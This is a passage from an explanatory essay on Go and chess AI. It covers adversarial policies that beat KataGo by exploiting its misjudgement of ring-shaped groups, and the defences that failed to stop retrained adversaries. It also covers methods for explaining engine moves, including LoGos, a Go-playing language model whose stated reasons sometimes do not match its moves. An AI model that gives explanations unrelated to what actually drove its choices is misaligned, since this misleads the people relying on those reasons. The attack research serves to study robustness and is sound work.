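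In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another rule of thumb that fails on rings. An eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually destroy it, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group has two eyes that look false by this rule but survives because its stones connect all the way round. A network that relied on the rule would underestimate the ring, but the adversary's attack depends on KataGo overestimating it. So the networks' mistakes on rings may come from several faulty shortcuts rather than a single counting error.

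### An experiment that could confirm it

Leela Zero would be the best engine for a direct test because it also misjudges rings but lacks KataGo's liberty inputs and global pooling. Researchers would build pairs of boards with the same number of liberties, one with a closed ring and one with a crosscut that breaks it. They would train a probe to predict liberty counts on ordinary groups, then apply it to both boards after every block of the network.

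If Wu is right, the two readings should agree until the reports have gone all the way round the ring, after which the reading on the closed ring should rise above the true count. A longer ring should take more blocks to reach the same excess. If the network merely treats large groups as safe, its evaluation could be wrong without the count rising in this way.

The researchers could then interfere with the count by replacing the activations at one point of the closed ring with those from the broken ring, in the channels that carry liberty information. This should stop the information from circulating around the ring and lower the engine's estimate of the ring's safety. The same edit on an unbranched row should affect the evaluation much less.

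The probe might fail even if the idea is correct. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* cites positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect when a large group is in atari, and suggests that networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb for liberties instead of one general method. If so, a double count could be spread over several channels, none of which resembles a total. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test, and Wu says in the interview that people still aren't entirely sure why networks make the mistake.

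### Teaching KataGo about rings

If rarity is the problem, adding examples should help. Since December 2022, some self-play games in KataGo's public training run have started from positions in which the ring attack is already under way. The share was 0.08 per cent at first and later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. According to Wu, KataGo's evaluations of such positions changed dramatically within two months. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 a KataGo network playing without search won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against the original adversary.

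But that adversary had learned to beat an older network. When Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would stop newly trained adversaries. They first attacked later networks from the same public run. The December 2023 network lost 65 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. It lost 27 per cent at 65,536 visits, according to the team's own summary, *Beyond the Board*. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, using a larger, elongated ring.

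For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the 2022 network. In each round they trained KataGo until it could resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could win again or reached a compute limit. During KataGo's training, 18 per cent of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, so that it would still play ordinary Go well.

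With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had already faced. The final adversary still won 42 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate adversary outside the nine rounds, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the victim. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

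The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design first used for image recognition. The researchers trained a 16-layer version by self-play. With 32,768 visits it won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman. An adversary fine-tuned against it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by exploiting rings.

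| Victim | Defence against rings | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions in training | 65,536 | 27% |
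| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring positions in training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Games against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences reliably, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. For example, the May 2024 network lost more often than its predecessor at 65,536 visits, but it also faced a different adversary. The table does show that every defended engine still lost a large share of its games to an adversary trained specifically for it. The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

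In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains why examples of one kind of ring help the network so little with others. Rings differ in size, in the number and size of their eyes, in whether the group inside is alive, and in whether the ring is also in a capturing race with a group outside. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. The network seems to transfer little of this knowledge to rings. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that the network still misjudges. Human players hardly notice the differences between the attacks and find none much harder to defend against than the others.

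### What the defences rule out

Convolutional networks are not necessary for the weakness, because a strong transformer engine without convolutional blocks has it too. At 512 visits, this engine lost 2.5 per cent of its games against the original adversary, which had never trained against it. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

KataGo could still be making the counting error that Wu proposed. The transformer might have learned a similar count, or a different shortcut that fails on the same shapes. Before anyone had tested a transformer, Wu wrote that he had no idea whether one would do better.

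Replacing some convolutional blocks with transformer blocks appears to help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that this change reduced the mean squared error on ring positions from 2.58 to 1.07. If the evaluations run from −1 to +1, as is usual, an engine that rated every position even would have an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong, and the mixed network was still slightly less accurate than an engine that rated every position even.

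The chance of a successful attack fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. According to an earlier version of the work, *ResTNet* (2024), this test used 24 games from Wang and colleagues. No adversary was trained against the mixed network, so the result is comparable to the defended KataGo's success against the original adversary, and that success did not last.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. An engine that only plays copies of itself gains little from building a ring, because both players misjudge the ring in the same way and neither learns to exploit the error. This idea fits the evidence, but every engine tested so far learned by self-play or something close to it, and the researchers accept that the fault could lie in deep learning more generally. Attacking an equally strong engine that had trained against a varied population of opponents would help to separate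 the two explanations.

Examples alone haven't solved the problem either, at least in the quantities tried so far, and neither have nine rounds of attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work if it could be produced efficiently.

One of their adversaries also found a weakness unrelated to rings. It beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo could normally recapture one stone, but here that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary arranges the board so that this brings one of its dead groups back to life.

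Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions didn't change when he changed the version of the repetition rule. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, and the network had apparently learned to ignore it in this shape. This blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgment of rings. A shortage of relevant examples can explain both failures, but difficulty counting round a loop can't explain this one.

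### Networks since May 2024

KataGo's training log records large new convolutional networks in March and April 2026 and the first transformers that summer. No published study appears to have trained an adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024, so it is unknown whether the newest networks still lose to a new ring attack.

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. The improvement is encouraging for people whose games produce a ring by accident. It is weaker evidence that KataGo can withstand an opponent who searches for the exceptions, since the May 2023 network also handled the known attack well until someone retrained the adversary.

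KataGo's published ratings can't show whether the new design fixes the weakness, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which may share it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was defeated, which is a reason to doubt the new design, but their engine had far less training than KataGo's and no ring positions to learn from. A useful test would first run the existing adversaries against a 2026 network, then train one of them further against it.

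### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the word "superhuman" no longer fits Go programs. KataGo reaches positions from which a weak human could easily win, and then loses. A person who knows the method can beat it repeatedly without a handicap.

"Superhuman" usually refers to average strength, meaning results against opponents who play to win at ordinary Go. By that standard KataGo remains far ahead, and the two-stone match of 2026 measured roughly how far. Worst-case strength is the result against the opponent best suited to beating this particular engine. Game theorists measure it by exploitability:

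exploitability = best possible result against the engine − result under perfect play

If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and both sides play each colour equally often, perfect players would average 0.5 against each other. An engine's exploitability is how far above 0.5 the best possible opponent would average against it, so the maximum is 0.5. One adversary averaged 0.973 against the 2022 KataGo at 4,096 visits, so that engine's exploitability is at least 0.473. An opponent that knows how can beat it almost as reliably as it could beat an engine that loses every game.

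An adversary's win rate gives only a minimum estimate of how exploitable an engine is, because a stronger adversary may exist. The win rate of 42 per cent against KataGo after nine rounds is below 50 per cent, so it doesn't prove exploitability by itself. KataGo's losses still show a serious fault, because they came from mistakes that human players know how to avoid. Tseng and colleagues apply a separate standard to such mistakes, and call an engine robust in the human sense only if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. None of the engines they defended met this standard.

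The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to KataGo. Its network doesn't change between games, so an attacker can repeat the same trap thousands of times until it works. Humans might show odd habits too if someone could play a million games against a professional whose memory reset after each one, but nobody can run that experiment. Still, a professional who had lost one large ring would be careful with the next, while KataGo wouldn't adjust until it was trained further.

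## Can an engine's reasons be put into words and taught?

A student can ask a teacher to explain a move, but an engine supplies only the move, some evaluations and the continuations it searched, so the player has to work out the reason. Researchers have tried several ways of supplying that reason, but they haven't all been trying to explain the same thing.

### Three different aims

Suppose Leela Zero declines to start a ladder because a breaker stands on the far side of the board. Someone describing the network would point to the breaker signal in channel 118. Someone explaining why declining is right would point out that the chased stones would connect to the breaker and escape. A teacher trying to improve a student's play might offer the "rule of six", the human shortcut for judging ladders.

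These explanations are all reasonable, but they serve different purposes. Knowing about channel 118 doesn't help anyone play. The rule of six helps, although nobody has shown that the network uses it. The escape would be a good reason to decline even if the network had chosen the move by luck.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the move. Faithfulness and usefulness don't always go together. Professionals improved their openings by studying engines' moves and evaluations, without any account of how the networks reached them.

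### Dividing an evaluation among the stones

Go players often explain a position by pointing to a few stones that work well together. A value network returns only one number for the whole board. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to divide KataGo's number among combinations of stones. They removed stones from a position, ran the network on what was left, and recorded White's advantage as the log odds of a White win. The effect of a combination of stones S is

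I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where

- the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself;
- |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in S and T;
- v(T) is White's advantage when the stones in T are on the board and the other stones under study are not.

For two stones, the effect is the advantage with both, minus the advantage with each one alone, plus the advantage with neither. Suppose White's advantage is 1.0 with both stones, 0.3 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 0.1 with neither. The effect is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. This part of White's advantage appears only when both stones are present, as might happen if they complete an eye together.

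Zhou and colleagues also allowed for effects that appear when at least one of several stones is present. For example, any one of three stones might be enough to break a ladder. They divided the evaluation between the two types of effect so that the total size of all the effects was as small as possible.

The number of boards to evaluate doubles with each stone studied, so the researchers studied only ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and left the rest of the position unchanged. Of the effects they measured, 80 to 85 per cent were negligible. But ten stones can form 1,024 combinations, so the remaining 15 to 20 per cent is still at least 150 effects in one position, far too many for a player to learn from. So the researchers looked for small sets of stones that recur within many of the larger combinations, and estimated how much each set contributes.

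Many of the combinations were also too large to be useful in other games. In one example, three patterns, each of three stones, carried over to a second board, but a pattern of eight stones did not. The researchers attribute this to the network's training, in which the two sides nearly always have similar numbers of stones. Removing several stones of one colour produces a board unlike those in training and shifts the network's evaluation. They adjusted the calculation to reduce this shift, but the altered boards remain unlike those of real games.

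Professional players compared the results with their own understanding of Go and agreed with the network in many cases but disagreed in a few. Zhou and colleagues see the disagreements as new insights into the game. Some may be, but KataGo's confident errors about rings show that its value output can be badly wrong on unusual boards. Someone would have to play out the disputed shapes with a deep search to see whether the network or the professionals were right.

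Any function of ten stones that are either present or absent can be written as a sum of effects like these, so the effects would add up to the network's output whether or not the network adds up shapes internally. Only a small share of the effects are large, which is a real finding about how the evaluation responds to changes on the board. But it doesn't cover the policy or the search, so it can't fully explain why KataGo chose a move.

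An earlier method explained imitations of an engine, and so described the engine itself only indirectly. Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, trained new networks to imitate ELF OpenGo's value output from part of the board, using either four overlapping regions of 13 by 13 points or nine of 10 by 10. They then traced which stones worked together with the latest move in these new networks. This narrows the explanation to one area, but a network that sees only one corner misses a ladder breaker in the opposite corner that ELF OpenGo can take into account.

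### Reasons that have to hold on new boards

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) looked for reasons one chess move is better than another. They expressed each reason as a motif, a short computer program that takes a board and returns true or false. For example, one motif checks whether the player to move is ahead in material.

They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and an alternative lost it. Stockfish then played out several continuations after each move. A good motif should be true in the positions that follow the better move and false in those that follow the weaker one.

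A motif can pass this test by accident. In one position, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two sets of boards but explained almost nothing about who was better. To catch such cases, Press and Golubev added near misses. They followed the better move for a while, then had the same player make a weaker move that lost the advantage. The resulting boards look much like the good ones, so an accidental feature often appears in both.

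The researchers showed a language model four boards of each main type and had it propose motifs. They tested these on 24 new boards, with eight good, eight bad and eight near misses. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. A motif that is right on seven good boards, all eight bad ones and two near misses scores 25 per cent.

When simply asked for motifs, the language models did poorly. Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, averaged 3.1 per cent. One of its motifs checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. The queens were on those squares in every near miss, so the motif scored zero.

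Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, builds a library of motifs before it explains any move. A language model proposes 100 motifs, and a program tests each on 200,000 positions, half good for the player to move and half bad. The motif about material is true in 61.5 per cent of the good positions and 5.5 per cent of the bad ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps motifs with a gap of more than one percentage point, unless they largely repeat a stronger motif. To explain a move, it chooses the three motifs that best combine a large overall gap with a close fit to the sample boards.

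With this method, Fable 5's average score rose from 3.1 to 29.6 per cent, and the average for all eight language models rose from 7.9 to 23.5 per cent. Each score is a motif's accuracy on its worst set of boards, not the share of explanations that were good. Random answers would average about 35 per cent, because they would be right about half the time in each set and only the lowest result counts. Real motifs can score lower because they often treat similar boards alike and so get a whole set wrong. BinProp's motifs are clearly less accidental than those from direct questions, but even Fable 5's were wrong on about 70 per cent of the boards in their worst set.

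Fifteen titled chess players then compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the result is compatible with no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time. When the researchers counted only the pairs on which everyone agreed, the preference rose to 74.6 per cent, but that figure comes from 71 choices and its interval also includes 50 per cent.

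Press and Golubev found better evidence that the scores measure something about chess. They used sets of ten motifs to predict which of two continuations Stockfish would rate higher, and predictions from higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish's ratings more often.

Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations but doesn't examine how Stockfish computes them. A motif about king safety could be an excellent reason for a move even if nothing in the engine corresponds to it. It could also merely accompany the real reason, because the player with the better position often has the safer king.

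These scores and preferences are for chess, but Press and Golubev report that the same method finds useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further tuning.

### A language model that gives reasons for its moves

A language model that plays Go can explain its moves in ordinary sentences. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one called LoGos, which discusses the position before it names a move. They had KataGo analyse more than ten million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, and used a template to turn the results into text. Each text listed several candidate moves with their likely continuations and win rates. They also trained LoGos on 100,000 human comments on Go games, and on worked solutions from mathematics and programming.

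In the next stage, LoGos wrote its own analyses and received a reward for each. KataGo's first choice earned up to 1, its second or third up to 0.8, and its fourth to tenth up to 0.6. Any other move earned 0.1 if the answer had the right format. The exact reward also depended on how closely LoGos estimated the win rate, but not on whether its explanation was true.

The larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6 per cent of 1,000 test positions. A high score is easier to get than it sounds, because several moves count as correct in each position. A KataGo network that imitates beginners scored 67.4 per cent, and one that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8 per cent. Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as comparable to human professionals, a level well below KataGo's.

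LoGos had particular trouble late in games. In one game against a program of mid-level professional strength, it was well ahead for 160 moves, then made several mistakes over the next 40 and lost. LoGos received each position as a list of moves and had to work out the board from it. When the researchers trained a version that also received the board as a grid of numbers, its accuracy stayed high even after move 200.

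Amateur players rated the moves and explanations separately in 226 answers.

| Explanation | Correct move | Incorrect move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

About one correct move in six came with an incorrect explanation. In one answer, LoGos chose the right move, D17, but called it a star point, a term that applies to D16. Many of the ambiguous explanations were too general to judge, such as a remark that a move creates influence. Half of the incorrect moves came with explanations that the players rated as correct, although there were only eight such moves.

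A correct move with a wrong explanation suggests that the stated reason was not what produced the move. But some of the text may still help LoGos choose. When the researchers first trained a smaller version on moves without the written analysis, it stayed below 50 per cent on the test even after the reward stage, compared with 88 per cent for the normal version. Learning to write out candidates and continuations evidently made a large difference, but the benefit could have come from the moves and win rates in the text rather than the verbal reasons around them.

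In one of its losses, LoGos wrote that it needed to respond to Black's stone at H8 and played nearby, but the best move was at H16. The stated reason matches the mistake, but it would also match if the network had already selected a local reply and then produced a sentence to fit it.

Ma and colleagues did not test whether the stated reasons determine the moves. An experimenter could stop LoGos halfway through an analysis, replace its argument for one move with an equally fluent argument for another, and let it finish. If LoGos often changed its move to match, the text would be influencing its choice. Changing only the verbal reasons in one test, and only the continuations and win rates in another, would show which part of the text influences the move.

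Even if the reasons guided LoGos's moves, they would not be KataGo's reasons. LoGos learned from KataGo's moves and evaluations and has no access to KataGo's activations, so it can learn to choose the same move through a different computation.

### Finding concepts that have no name

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the same kind of network for concepts that people might not know, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

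They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a list of weights like a linear probe's. AlphaZero's search supplied the examples. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with lines that it rated clearly lower or visited less. They then looked for weights v whose weighted sum of the activations was never lower on the preferred line:

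v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where

- z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line;
- z⁻ₜ is the same list for an inferior line.

The method picks the weights with the smallest total size that still satisfy these conditions, which sets most of them to zero. A list of only zeros would also satisfy the conditions, so in practice the method needs a minimum difference between the two lines. Suppose v is (0.5, 0, −1). If the activations are (2, 7, 0.5) on the preferred line and (1, 3, 1) on the inferior one, the weighted sums are 0.5 and −0.5, so the condition holds. The second activation has no effect because its weight is zero. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something.

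To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions in which the finished AlphaZero disagreed with a version 75 Elo points weaker from earlier in its training. This gave 3,974 positions from 1,308 games.

Schut and colleagues first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of strategic themes, the conditions held in 92 per cent of new examples. Pushing the activations towards a theme's direction also made the policy solve more puzzles on that theme, so these directions can affect AlphaZero's moves. The reported experiment did not test the newly discovered concepts in this way, so the evidence that they affect play is indirect.

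To find which candidate concepts were useful for teaching, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on less than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A control student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

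The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the main patterns in its activations for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human patterns did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both tests.

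This filter measures novelty only by comparing two collections of games. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in human games, perhaps because opponents avoid it. One chosen concept included a bishop move that provokes a weakening pawn move, and the researchers acknowledge that people already know this trick. They think the new part may be a queen sacrifice that the weakness makes possible several moves later.

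### Four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the study. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They spent two hours solving these puzzles at home, one hour studying AlphaZero's best lines for them, and two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments contained no faulty reasoning.

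The published scores are anonymous percentages. The numbers of correct answers below follow from the percentages and the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before study and 24 after. If every answer were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only a few per cent of the time. But each player gave many of the answers, so they may not have been independent. The players also saw different puzzles after study, which may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied.

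The study describes no control group of players, although the experiment with student networks had the control needed. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines for random positions and then solved the same final puzzles. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the four players learned the particular concepts or just that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves and often switches to the other side of the board. Giving half the players the two sets of puzzles in reverse order would have shown whether one set was easier.

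The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. The scores and the players' comments make that plausible, but they don't show that the selected concepts caused the improvement. The results differed between concepts. One grandmaster went from zero to two correct answers out of four on the concept with the bishop move. On another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before study but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

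The grandmasters learned from examples, not from a verbal explanation. The researchers tried to interpret each new concept by calculating which known concepts tend to occur with it. For instance, they linked the concept involving the bishop move to space and to recapturing pieces. But their map contained 29 per cent of all possible links between concepts, so a new concept will usually be linked to some known ones. These links suggest what a concept is about but don't define it.

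### When the engine's move is poor advice

In one puzzle, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to g4 and forced a draw. The position was a draw with correct play, and several other moves would also have kept it level. The grandmaster objected that g4 was the worst of these moves in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and given White a chance to go wrong.

AlphaZero's evaluation, like KataGo's, assumes an opponent of equal strength, so it doesn't rate a draw higher for being hard for a human opponent to hold. A Go teacher might sensibly recommend a move that loses half a point but avoids a fight the student can't read.

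The grandmaster study measured how often players chose AlphaZero's move, so a player who learned to force this draw would have counted as improved. To find out whether an engine's explanations make people play better, researchers would need to compare players' results against human opponents before and after they study the explanations.
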